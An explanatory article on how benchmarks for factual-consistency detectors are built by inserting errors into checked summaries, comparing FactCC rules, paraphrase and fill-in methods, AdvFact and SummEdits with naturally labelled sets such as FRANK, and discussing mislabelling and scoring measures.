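# How benchmarks are built by inserting errors into correct summaries, and whether those errors resemble real ones

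## Why put errors into summaries on purpose?

Language models write fluent summaries, but these sometimes contain statements that the original text does not support, such as a wrong date, a quotation given to the wrong person, or a cause that the original never mentions. Researchers therefore build programs that compare a summary with its original and flag such statements. To test these programs, they need benchmarks, which are sets of summaries already labelled as right or wrong.

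To get summaries with errors, researchers can collect summaries from models and have people label them, or they can insert errors into summaries they know are correct. The inserted errors exist only in the test, but inserting them is appealing because labelling is slow and the labels are often wrong.

### Terms and an example

The text that a summary condenses is its *source document*. Here is an invented one:

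> Eastmere town council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street library. The branch will shut on 1 June. Councillor Ana Ruiz, who voted against the closure, said the nearest other library is four miles away. The council expects to save £90,000 a year.

And a summary of it:

> Eastmere council has voted to close the Harbour Street library on 1 June, a move it expects will save £90,000 a year.

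A summary is *consistent* if the source document supports everything in it, and *inconsistent* otherwise. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition. A single unsupported detail makes the whole summary inconsistent. A consistent summary may still paraphrase the source or state something a reader can infer from it, such as that the motion passed by five votes.

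A summary is checked against its document rather than against the world, so even a true statement can make it inconsistent. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. The summary supplied with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London correctly puts the election in 2016, but the article doesn't give the year. Summaries supplied with a dataset are called *reference summaries*. In XSum, the collection of BBC articles studied in that paper, journalists wrote the reference summaries as opening sentences for their articles. They often included facts missing from the rest of the article, so it is risky to assume that a reference summary is consistent without checking it.

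Maynez and colleagues also drew the distinction that most later work uses. An *intrinsic* error misuses or recombines information from the source document, such as "Ana Ruiz voted to close the library" or "the library will shut on Tuesday". An *extrinsic* error adds information that the document does not contain, as in "the council is closing the library because visitor numbers have fallen". Many papers call both kinds hallucinations. The team's annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 XSum articles and found such errors in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the errors were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false as well as unsupported.

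### Scoring a detector

A *detector* is a program that takes a document and a summary and checks whether the summary is consistent with the document. Some detectors answer yes or no, and others return a number. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) writes this number as *f*(*d*, *s*) for a document *d* and a summary *s*. To turn it into a yes or no, the user picks a threshold *t* and calls the summary consistent if *f*(*d*, *s*) is greater than *t*.

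Plain accuracy is a poor way to grade the verdicts, because the two classes are rarely equal in size. SummEval, for example, is a widely used set of 1,600 labelled model summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.4% of them are inconsistent, so a program that always answered "consistent" would be right about 82% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the detector's accuracy on the consistent summaries and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones.

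Suppose a test has eight consistent summaries and two inconsistent ones. A program that labels every summary "consistent" has an accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. A second program that correctly labels six of the consistent summaries and both inconsistent ones also has an accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%.

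The other common measure is *ROC AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random consistent summary higher than a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two consistent summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two inconsistent ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The detector correctly orders three of the four pairs of a consistent and an inconsistent summary, failing only on 0.6 against 0.7, so the ROC AUC is 0.75.

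Benchmark builders disagree about whether to prefer balanced accuracy or ROC AUC. *SummaC* (2021) used balanced accuracy as its main measure and ROC AUC as its second, while *TRUE* (2022), which put 11 datasets into one format, recommends ROC AUC. ROC AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, as *WeCheck* (2022) notes, but a high ROC AUC doesn't guarantee accurate classification at a given threshold. A detector that gives consistent summaries 0.99 and 0.98 and inconsistent ones 0.97 and 0.96 has a perfect ROC AUC of 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it passes all four, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The subtitle of *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) describes this problem: "When the AUC doesn't predict Accuracy". A threshold that suits one kind of text also may not suit another. For every scoring detector that Tang and colleagues tried, the best thresholds were higher on average for summaries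 of CNN and Daily Mail articles than for the freer one-sentence summaries of XSum.

### Three kinds of provenance

In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks of this kind differ, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort them by provenance, their term for how the errors got in.

- *Natural* benchmarks contain what models wrote when they were doing the task as intended. Someone gives the Eastmere article to a summariser and then looks for errors in the result.
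- *Semi-natural* benchmarks also contain errors that models really made, but under conditions that invite them. The builders of one such benchmark, PsiloQA, withheld the text that a model needed to answer a question. With the Eastmere article, one could remove the sentence about 1 June and then ask for a summary that includes the closing date.
- *Synthetic* benchmarks contain errors that the builders created directly, for instance by changing "1 June" to "1 July" in a finished summary.

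An *inserted error* is one that an *editor* (a rule, a model or a person) creates by changing a summary. A *natural error* is an inconsistency that a model produces while trying to summarise correctly.

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. They write the score as *S*(*d*; *B*), where *d* is now the detector and *B* the benchmark. It is the average grade of the detector's answers on examples drawn from the benchmark's distribution, *D*. Where the errors come from affects *D*, so replacing natural errors with inserted ones can change *S* even if the detector, the measure and the meaning of the labels stay the same.

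### The trouble with labelling what models write

Natural benchmarks come closest to the errors a detector has to find in use, but people have to label them. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes a benchmark of 2,250 model-written news summaries. Three crowd workers checked every sentence against the article and named the type of any error. Each worker took a tutorial and had to score at least 85% on a qualification test. Even for this natural benchmark, the researchers used inserted errors to check the workers. They added sentences with an added negation or a swapped pronoun to the ends of summaries, and blocked workers who got fewer than half of these right.

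*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate from FRANK that each sample took 30 minutes of annotator time. At that rate, 2,250 summaries would take about 1,125 hours.

Even with all this care, the workers agreed only moderately on whether a sentence was factual, with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Taking the majority of three helped a good deal, and on a small sample the majority matched an expert at 0.86. But some errors are hard to see. Suppose a summary of the Eastmere article reads, "The council will close the library. She said the nearest other one is four miles away." "She" refers to nobody in the summary, but a reader who has just read the article fills in Ana Ruiz without noticing. Pagnoni and colleagues found that when two workers marked a reference error of this sort and the third disagreed,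 the third had usually marked no error at all, although the instructions warned about exactly this case.

Tang and colleagues later merged nine sets of labelled summaries, including FRANK, into a benchmark called AggreFact. While removing duplicates, they found 100 summaries with opposite labels in two datasets. For 98 of these, the two datasets were FRANK and the one by Maynez and colleagues, both labelled by trained annotators.

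Laban and colleagues then looked for errors that all the annotators had missed. They ran GPT-4 on the part of AggreFact that covers more recent summarisers and selected the 101 summaries that GPT-4 classified as inconsistent but the benchmark labelled consistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanation for each one and judged 80 of the explanations correct or partly correct, meaning that they identified a real inconsistency. The team concluded that at least 6% of the samples were mislabelled (the paper's introduction gives more than 7%). The figure is a minimum because the check could find only errors that GPT-4 detected in summaries labelled "consistent".

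A person who has just read a confident explanation may be inclined to agree with it. This doubt also applies to the recheck by Atasoy and colleagues, whose two adjudicators saw the models' reasons before deciding. Where two models agreed with each other against the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases from SummEval and 15 of 21 from QAGS, another set of news summaries. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) guarded against this by showing their two experts neither the original label nor the models' answer. On a sample from the dataset of Maynez and colleagues, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the labels, and the experts found 16.9% of the labels to be wrong, which is a high error rate. But the experts upheld more than half of the labels the models disputed, which suggests some caution about the less strict checks, although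 the models in this study were also older and some were much smaller.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues report the worst figure: they confirmed inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries labelled consistent. A language model proposed possible errors, which the researchers then reviewed themselves. They also discarded 181 examples from their wider collection because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real.

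Wrong labels add noise and also favor detectors that miss the same errors as the annotators. A detector that catches an error the annotators missed loses a point for it. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores about 94%, and nearly perfect detectors become hard to rank.

Natural errors also become rarer as summarisers improve. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles in FRANK, the weakest model made errors in about 75% of its summaries and BART, the best, in about 24%. Annotators must therefore read roughly four BART summaries to find one with an error. Newer models also make different mistakes, so annotators have to start again every few years, which is why Tang and colleagues call for "living" benchmarks.

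### What editing offers

To insert an error, the builder starts from a *seed summary*, which someone has checked against the document, and changes one thing in it. In the Eastmere summary, the builder changes £90,000 to £19,000. The summary is now inconsistent with the document, and the builder knows exactly where the error is. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, used this method to build HaluCheck, a benchmark of over 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts. (Its texts are encyclopedia passages, question-answering material and records of AI agents at work, not summaries.) They write that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate. Because they keep both the original words and the replacement, they can test whether a detector notices that a text contains an error, finds it and corrects it.

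The builder also decides what kinds of error to insert, how many of each, and how blatant they are. Qiu and colleagues grade theirs as obvious, moderate or subtle. In the Eastmere summary, a saving of £90 million might count as an obvious error and one of £110,000 as a moderate error. The seed and its edited copy form a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ by one small change, so if a detector passes one and flags the other, that change must be the reason.

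Someone still has to check each edited summary, because an edit may not introduce an error. If "voted" becomes "decided", the Eastmere summary is as consistent as before. But a person who has already read the document can judge a small edit quickly. Laban and colleagues used this approach to build SummEdits, a benchmark of edited summaries in ten domains, for about $300 a domain. They estimate that labelling at FRANK's pace would have cost $6,000.

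The drawback of this control is that the editor, not a summariser, determines what the errors look like. A rule that swaps numbers will produce many wrong numbers, whether or not summarisers often make that mistake. A language model told to add a mistake may also produce its own patterns of error. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors in SummEdits depends heavily on ChatGPT, which made the edits. Belikova and Rykov warn that good results on synthetic data may not carry over to errors that models make without being told to.

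Benchmark builders can try to make inserted errors resemble real ones. Before writing their edits, Qiu and colleagues measured which kinds of names and figures appeared most often in false statements by language models. Numbers and dates ranked high, so they made changes to these one of their main categories. This makes the inserted errors more likely to be of the right kind, but they could still be easier to spot than natural ones, or contain traces of the editing that give them away. A detector that scores well on such a test might therefore still miss the errors a summariser makes.

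## How do rules and language models insert an error?

The earliest methods used simple rules to insert errors. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a detector, FactCC, but judged that paying people to label enough examples would cost too much. They wrote a program that changes a sentence and labels the result according to the kind of change. This gave them about a million training examples at almost no cost. Most automatic methods since then have assigned labels the same way. Nobody reads the edited text, so a label can be wrong if the edit doesn't affect the meaning as assumed.

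### The FactCC rules

FactCC's rules edit sentences from news articles, not summaries. Summarisers at the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages, so a sentence from the article could stand in for a summary. The sentence also needs no checking, because an article always supports its own sentences.

For each article, the program picks one sentence at random and stores it as a consistent example. It paraphrases the sentence by back-translation, which means translating it into another language and back into English, and stores the paraphrases as consistent too. It then runs every error rule on every stored sentence and stores the results as inconsistent. A separate rule adds noise to examples of both kinds, because summarisers sometimes repeat or drop words. Applied to the Eastmere summary, the rules could give these results:

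| Rule | What it needs | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | a translation system | "Eastmere council has decided to shut the library in Harbour Street on 1 June…" | consistent |
| Entity swap | an entity recogniser | "Ana Ruiz has voted to close the Harbour Street library…" | inconsistent |
| Number swap | an entity recogniser | "…to close the Harbour Street library on Tuesday…" | inconsistent |
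| Pronoun swap | a list of pronouns | no change, as the summary has no "he" or "she" | none |
| Negation | a list of auxiliary verbs | "Eastmere council has not voted to close…" | inconsistent |
| Noise | nothing | "Eastmere council has has voted…" | unchanged |

An entity recogniser is a program that finds names, dates and quantities in a text. The two swapping rules take their replacements from the same article, so they produce only intrinsic errors.

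Some labels are wrong because back-translation sometimes changes the meaning of a sentence and the error rules sometimes leave it unchanged. In one example from Kryściński and colleagues, a prosecutor's office releases a picture in support of bribery charges. After back-translation, it issues photos to support bribery allegations. The new sentence is labeled "consistent", although a charge is a formal accusation and an allegation may not be.

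An error rule can also leave a summary true. For example, the entity rule might replace "Eastmere council" with "Eastmere town council". The program accepts the swap because the names differ, but both refer to the same body. The number swap in the table is doubtful too, because "has voted to close the library on Tuesday" can mean that the vote was on Tuesday. The noise rule deletes words at random, so it can remove the "not" that the negation rule added.

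Other edits are obviously wrong. The swaps treat people, places and institutions as interchangeable, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". They also treat dates and all other numbers as interchangeable, so the Eastmere closure might "save four miles a year".

Kryściński and colleagues used these inserted errors only to train FactCC. To test it, they themselves labelled 503 sentences from real model summaries, after finding that crowd workers agreed too little to be reliable. Wrong labels do more harm in a test than in training, where a detector can still learn a good deal if some labels are wrong. Later users have sometimes tested models on the inserted errors too. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (2024) describes the rule-edited sentences and uses a balanced selection of correct and incorrect ones to test chat models.

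The rules came from a study of real errors, which most often involved names, numbers and pronouns. But most of the errors FactCC got wrong were failures of common sense, and Kryściński and colleagues found these hard to write rules for. Other researchers therefore tried using a language model to insert the errors.

### Low-ranked paraphrases

A language model can paraphrase a sentence in several ways and rank the versions by probability. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) used a paraphrasing model to generate ten versions of each sentence and took their errors from the lowest-ranked ones. They assumed that the top versions are usually faithful and that new material in the lowest ones is usually wrong.

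They labelled parts of a sentence, not the whole of it. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, so that "close the library" contains the arc *close → library*. Write *d*(·) for the set of arcs in a sentence, *x* for the original, *h\** for a known good paraphrase and *h*₁ for the model's top-ranked version. Each arc *a* in a low-ranked version then gets a label as follows:

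- supported, if *a* is in *d*(*x*) or *d*(*h\**);
- no label, if *a* is in *d*(*h*₁) but in neither of those, because the best version may have found a valid new wording;
- unsupported, in all other cases.

Suppose a low-ranked version of the Eastmere summary says that the council "has voted to sell the Harbour Street library". The arc *sell → library* appears in none of the trusted versions, so the method correctly labels it unsupported. If the version instead replaces "close" with "shut", the meaning doesn't change, but the method still labels *shut → library* unsupported unless a trusted version also uses "shut". The method makes the opposite mistake when an arc from a trusted version appears in a new context. In "the council has refused to close the library", it still counts *close → library* as supported.

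Goyal and Durrett found both kinds of mistake when they labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand. Their labels matched the automatic ones 82% of the time. They also tried cutting words from the source instead of changing the sentence. If they cut "on 1 June" from the source, a sentence that gives the date now contains an extrinsic error but still reads naturally. This works only if the source doesn't give the date elsewhere.

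These methods were first used on single sentences. To make training data for summaries, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, took the tenth-best paraphrase of each reference summary. For comparison, they also ran the FactCC rules on XSum's reference summaries. When applied to reference summaries, the methods also assume that each summary was correct before editing. Goyal and Durrett cite a figure suggesting that about three quarters of XSum's reference summaries were not correct.

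An error in a reference summary mostly affects the examples labelled consistent. The Zac Goldsmith summary, for example, is labelled consistent even though it contains an unsupported year. An edited copy of a wrong reference usually has two errors instead of one, so the label "inconsistent" is still right. But an edit can also correct the original error. If a reference wrongly says that the Eastmere library will close in May, the negation rule produces "will not close in May", which is true. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) contains a real case in which adding "did not" to a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen made it correct. In that study, GPT-4o added the negations, and each claim's new label depended on whether the claim was originally true or false. *GO FIGURE* by Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) relies on a weaker assumption,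 that the original is at least as consistent as its edited copy, but this also fails when an edit corrects an error.

### Rules for testing: AdvFact

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, used rules to test detectors. They took 140 sentences from model summaries that FactCC had misjudged and sorted the mistakes by cause. The largest group (31%) was correct summaries that FactCC had rejected because they left out a detail. The researchers then wrote four rules, each based on one cause.

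- *Antonym substitution* finds a verb or adjective and looks up its opposite in WordNet, a database of word meanings. "Voted to close" becomes "voted to open". The label is inconsistent.
- *Numerical editing* makes examples of both kinds. "On 1 June" can become "after 1 June", which is inconsistent, or "before 10 June", which is consistent.
- *Entity replacement* swaps a name for another of the same type, or shortens a person's name and keeps the label consistent, as when "Ana Ruiz" becomes "Ana".
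- *Syntactic pruning* uses a parser to find subordinate clauses and phrases such as "on 1 June", and deletes them. The label is consistent.

AdvFact consists of 24 diagnostic tests, made by applying each of four rules to six sets of sentences. One set comes from articles, one from reference summaries, and four from collections of labelled model summaries.

Chen and colleagues left out synonym swaps because a supposed synonym can change the meaning and make the label uncertain. Pruning can also change the meaning. The Eastmere article supports "There is no other library within three miles", but cutting the last three words makes the sentence false, and the rule still labels it consistent. The researchers checked 50 edits per rule and found that the label was right for 90% of the antonym and pruning edits, 96% of the entity edits and 98% of the number edits. Some edits were odd, such as one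 that had children decorating eggs on the south lawn of the "black house".

They tried six detectors. Besides FactCC, these included DAE, the arc-based detector of Goyal and Durrett, and FEQA, which asks questions about a summary and compares the answers that the summary and the document give. The other three were the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Their accuracy on sentences taken from articles, in per cent, was:

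| Detector | Unedited | Antonyms | Numbers | Entities | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (MNLI) | 76 | 28 | 30 | 38 | 80 |
| RoBERTa (MNLI) | 93 | 12 | 23 | 32 | 94 |
| ELECTRA (MNLI) | 80 | 26 | 32 | 39 | 80 |
| DAE | 67 | 35 | 39 | 42 | 69 |
| FEQA | 81 | 28 | 39 | 46 | 72 |
| FactCC | 73 | 35 | 62 | 83 | 68 |

FactCC was trained on swapped numbers and names, and it detects them far better than the other detectors do. It misses most antonyms, which were not in its training data. These figures are plain accuracy. Since the unedited and pruned sentences are all labelled consistent and the antonym sentences are all labelled inconsistent, a detector that accepts nearly everything will score very high on the first two and very low on the third. Comparing how often a detector rejects sentences with and without the edit is more informative. FactCC rejects 27% of the unedited sentences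 and 35% of those with an antonym, so the antonym has little effect.

FactCC labels 59% of unedited reference summaries inconsistent, and 63% of those with antonym edits. Its accuracy rises from 41% to 63% mainly because that label counts as correct only after the edit. Chen and colleagues explain that the references paraphrase their articles heavily, which leads FactCC to misclassify them as inconsistent.

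The same rules can make training data. Chen and colleagues added about 35,000 of their edited examples to FactCC's training data and retrained it. The share of antonyms it caught in edited versions of the sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled rose from 9% to 80%. Its accuracy stayed at 88% on the original sentences, where any errors were made by summarisers, and rose by 1.3 to 4.4 points on the other three collections of model summaries. A detector trained on examples made with the same rules as a test can therefore improve greatly on that test while improving little on real summaries.

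### Training a model to write false summaries

A paraphraser makes mistakes only by accident. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, trained a model to make them on demand, and to make either intrinsic or extrinsic ones. They had no collection of false summaries to train it on. Their solution was to train the model to restore missing phrases in correct summaries, and then to take the correct phrases away. With the Eastmere article and summary, the method works like this:

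1. A program extracts who did what from the article and the reference summary. It collects actions such as "voted to close" and "expects to save", and participants or details such as "Eastmere town council", "Councillor Ana Ruiz" and "£90,000 a year".
2. It drops one detail from each extracted fact, reduces the main words to their dictionary forms and shuffles everything into two lists, so that the model can't copy a fact whole.
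3. It blanks out one or more phrases in the summary: "____ has voted to close the Harbour Street library on 1 June".
4. It adds the code "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", chosen at random.
5. During training, the model learns to restore the original summary. Under the intrinsic code the missing phrase is somewhere in the lists. Under the extrinsic code the program has removed it, so the model has to supply a phrase of its own.
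6. To generate false summaries, the program gives the model new articles and removes the correct phrases under both codes. With the intrinsic code the model should now pick a wrong phrase from the lists, giving "Councillor Ana Ruiz has voted to close…". With the extrinsic code it should invent one, such as "The county council".
7. The program stores the original summary as consistent and the new one as inconsistent.

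The labels depend on the reference summaries being correct and on the model filling the blanks incorrectly, but it sometimes fills them correctly. For example, one reference summary said that cocktail sales had risen by more than 10% in two years, and the model wrote "Cocktails have soared in popularity over the past two years", which the article supports. In a check of 200 outputs, 86% of those written under the intrinsic code and 81% of those under the extrinsic code were actually inconsistent. Under the extrinsic code, the model produced the requested type of error only 65% of the time, perhaps because copying a phrase from the list is easier than inventing one. The model could also write nonsense, such as that the footballer Luis Suarez "took three minutes to ignite symbolism".

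Utama and colleagues made these examples for training, and argue that a detector can still learn well from labels with this much noise. The same data would make a poor test, because with equal numbers of examples from the two codes, about one in six "inconsistent" labels would be wrong. A perfect detector would then have a balanced accuracy of about 92%, even if every reference summary were correct.

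Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) used a simpler fill-in-the-blank method in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*. Their program masks a subject, an object or the relation between them in a reference summary, and a language model given the article proposes phrases to fill the blank. The program skips the most probable proposals and uses those ranked 5 to 15. For "Eastmere council has voted to close ____ on 1 June", the top proposal might be "the Harbour Street library" and the ninth "the town hall".

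Like Goyal and Durrett's method, this one assumes that low-ranked outputs are usually wrong, but it changes only one phrase. The team chose the range of ranks after checking 500 examples by hand and finding that more than 90% of the replacements were wrong. A low-ranked phrase can still be correct, as "the Harbour Street branch" would be here.

The false summaries in this case are used to train a corrector, a model that learns to turn an edited summary back into the reference. Bad references are a more serious problem here, because a corrector trained with the Goldsmith summary as its target learns to put an unsupported date into a summary. Balachandran and colleagues nevertheless built more than 700,000 of their edited examples from XSum.

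### Which methods are still in use

The old rules are still common in 2026, though often outside summarisation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which covers Sinhala-to-English translation, swaps names, substitutes antonyms from WordNet and changes numbers. It also exchanges subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager", but leaves pronouns alone because "him contacted she" would be too easy to catch. Another of its methods samples from a model at high temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to appear. This is similar to using low-ranked paraphrases.

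*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) swaps names and numbers and negates statements in the passages that a question-answering system looks up before it answers. Many passages contain no number or listed name to change, so a request to corrupt three passages may corrupt fewer. The test program therefore records whether each edit happened. In an earlier version, a rounding formula caused at least one passage to be corrupted even when the requested share was zero, so the supposedly clean condition contained errors.

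Much of the recent work prompts a general language model instead of training a special generator, as Falsesum did. *PrefixNLI* (2025) used a model to add errors to summaries and tag the false phrases, then trained a detector on the results. Some prompts told the model to get a minor detail wrong, and others told it to merge several facts into one false generalisation, which would be difficult to write as a rule. *TrueBrief* (2026) makes bad summaries by replacing names and adding unsupported material, then uses them to train a small summariser to avoid such errors.

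Other papers use prompted edits to test automatic scores. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) has a model damage correct texts to a requested level and checks whether the scores fall as the damage increases. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with answers to questions, and cites AdvFact and GO FIGURE as precedents. It uses a model for the substitutions so that the errors stay plausible, but the model can fail to change the rest of the text to match. In the paper's example, the model moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August but leaves a later sentence that puts the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2".

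When a language model inserts the error, labelling the result automatically means assuming that the model followed the prompt. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) prompted GPT-4.1-mini to replace one sentence of a summary with a sentence containing at least one detail that a reader couldn't infer from the article. Given the Eastmere article, a model might write "The motion passed by five votes". The article never mentions that margin, but a reader could infer it from the vote of 7 to 2, so the summary would be consistent with the article and its label would be wrong.

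*ReFACT* (2025), a test made from answers to scientific questions, checks in two steps that its edits introduce errors. After a language model negates a statement or replaces a term, a second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, filters out replacements that are only synonyms. Human annotators then read the remaining answers and keep only those that are coherent and wrong. *SummEdits* also uses human judges, but it keeps the harmless edits as examples of consistent summaries.

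## How does SummEdits turn a few checked summaries into a benchmark?

When a person reads every edit, it matters much less whether the model making the edits followed its instructions. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark this way in *SummEdits*, the published version of *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*. They collected ten kinds of documents, from news stories to scenes from Shakespeare, along with summaries of them, and threw out the faulty summaries. A language model then wrote many edited copies of each remaining summary, and people labelled the copies.

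### Four principles

The team had just found wrong labels in AggreFact, and they set four principles to avoid the same trouble:

- Every summary is either consistent or inconsistent, with no grades in between.
- The summaries have no other faults, such as broken sentences or bad formatting, that could influence a verdict.
- The label doesn't depend on who gives it, so annotators working separately should agree.
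- The errors are varied and the texts come from realistic settings.

The first principle was a response to DialSummEval, an older set of dialogue summaries that annotators rated for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. Detectors mostly gave clear results for summaries with very high or very low ratings, but their results varied widely for those in the middle. Among summaries with an average rating of about 3.5, GPT-4 labeled 46% as consistent, Google's PaLM 2 94% and Google's Bard 18%. It is hard to tell which model was right, because a rating of 3.5 doesn't establish whether a summary contains an error.

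### The three steps

1. *Check the seed.* The builder chooses documents from one domain and finds or generates a summary of each. An annotator reads both and answers two questions: does the summary have any flaw of language or format, and does the document support it? The builder drops any summary that fails on either count.
2. *Edit it.* A person or a model makes many small changes to each remaining seed summary, each time starting again from the original. Laban and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The code repository, Salesforce's *Factual Consistency in Summarization* (2023), contains one prompt for edits that should keep the summary consistent and another for edits that should make it inconsistent.
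3. *Label the edits.* The annotator who checked the seed reads each edited summary and labels it consistent, inconsistent or *borderline*. The last label is for edits that make the summary unclear or whose effect is a matter of opinion. The builder removes these and keeps the rest.

One of the Shakespeare seeds summarises a scene in which characters discuss the consequences of banishing Marcius. Cominius warns that Marcius's alliance with the Volscians will put Rome in great danger. In one edited copy, the characters "ponder" the consequences instead of discussing them, and the alliance becomes a "collaboration". The annotator labelled this copy consistent. In another copy, which the annotator labelled inconsistent, Marcius has an alliance with the Romans that endangers the Volscians.

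Even the harmless edit involves some judgement. A strict reader might object that people can ponder something in silence but can't discuss it that way. The annotator could have set the case aside by labelling it borderline, but evidently thought the meaning was close enough.

The same person does both human steps because reading the document takes most of the time. Laban and colleagues recommend about 30 edits per seed, so the annotator can label about 30 edited summaries after reading the document once. Their annotation screen hid the edits until the annotator had answered the questions about the seed. It then showed each edited summary with the deleted and inserted words marked.

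This arrangement also makes the first step more important. If the annotator overlooks an error in the seed, every harmless edit of that seed keeps the error and is probably labelled "consistent". An average seed produces about ten consistent examples, so one oversight could make about ten labels wrong. To guard against this, the team had more than one person annotate some of the seeds. They also trained the two professional annotators on ten seeds, each with about 30 edits that the researchers had already labelled.

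### The yield of one domain

For most domains the team started with 40 documents. Across the benchmark, 58% of the seeds passed the first step, and the annotators marked about 6% of the edits as borderline. With the recommended 30 edits per seed, one domain should therefore yield:

- 40 × 0.58 ≈ 23 seed summaries
- 23.2 × 30 ≈ 696 edited summaries
- 696 × 0.94 ≈ 654 finished examples

The real domains come close to this. They have 635 examples on average and 6,348 in total, of which 37% are consistent. The smallest, a set of meeting transcripts, has 431, and the largest, a set of US bills, has 853. If every seed had 30 edits, about 15 of the 40 meeting summaries and about 30 of the 40 bill summaries must have passed the first step. Fewer meeting summaries may have passed because each answers a particular question about the meeting, and the annotators also rejected those that answered it badly.

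By the same arithmetic, the benchmark's 6,348 summaries come from only about 225 documents, so they are not fully independent. A detector that misunderstands one bill may misjudge many of the 28 or so summaries made from it. A score on SummEdits is therefore less precise than a score on 6,348 summaries of different documents would be.

### What it cost

The annotation took about 150 hours at $20 an hour, or $3,000 in total and $300 per domain. That is about 85 seconds per finished example, including the time spent reading documents and rejecting seeds.

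For their $6,000 estimate of the cost of conventional annotation, Laban and colleagues took the figure of 30 minutes per summary from FRANK and assumed the same hourly pay. At that pace, 600 summaries take 300 hours and cost 20 times as much as a SummEdits domain.

The comparison somewhat favours SummEdits, because FRANK used three workers per summary, whereas a single person labelled most of the SummEdits examples. If the 30 minutes are the three workers' combined time, each spent ten minutes on a summary, and SummEdits is about seven times cheaper per reading rather than 20 times. That would still be a large saving, but the $6,000 would also have paid for examples of natural errors, which SummEdits doesn't contain.

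The low price matters most for specialised uses. A company that wants to check summaries of its own sales calls is unlikely to find an existing benchmark for them, but it could build one from 40 transcripts in about two working days of annotation. Laban and colleagues did almost the same for two of their domains, sales calls and sales emails, using texts that ChatGPT invented because no public collection existed.

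### What the edits change

The average edit inserts 3.6 words and deletes 3.5. One of the researchers tagged 200 summaries by hand to find out what kinds of error these edits produce. The team used these labelled examples to choose a prompt for GPT-4, which then tagged all the inconsistent summaries. A summary can have several tags.

| Type of edit | What it could look like in the Eastmere summary | Share of inconsistent summaries | GPT-4's balanced accuracy |
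|---|---|---|---|
| Entity change | "the Harbour Street school" | 78% | 82.2% |
| Antonym | "voted to open" | 48% | 81.3% |
| Invented fact | "because visitor numbers have fallen" | 22% | 87.0% |
| Negation | "has not voted to close" | 18% | 92.7% |

The shares add up to 166%, so the average inconsistent summary has about 1.7 types of error. Summaries with more types are easier for detectors to catch. Entity changes are so common partly because the category covers any name or phrase that the editor changed in a way that alters the meaning.

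The percentages are also rough. On the hand-tagged summaries, GPT-4 found 92% of the researcher's tags. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the researcher's tags it found with the share of its tags that were right, was 0.85. Together, these figures imply that about one in five of GPT-4's tags was wrong.

Every detector that the team tested did best on negations, but GPT-3.5-turbo used them in fewer than a fifth of its inconsistent summaries.

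### The results of 2023

The team tested three specialised detectors and a range of language models. All the language models received the same prompt, with no worked examples. In the preprint, Laban and colleagues had also run many of the same detectors on 150 hand-picked examples from FactCC's rule-edited data, with 25 examples of each of five error types and 25 correct sentences. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for both tests. (For the language models, the FactCC figures are averages over three prompts.)

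| Detector | FactCC's rule-made errors | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 67.2 | 55.7 |
| SummaC | 96.8 | 58.8 |
| QAFactEval | 93.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4, shown the seed summary | not tested | 88.9 |
| People | not tested | 90.9 |

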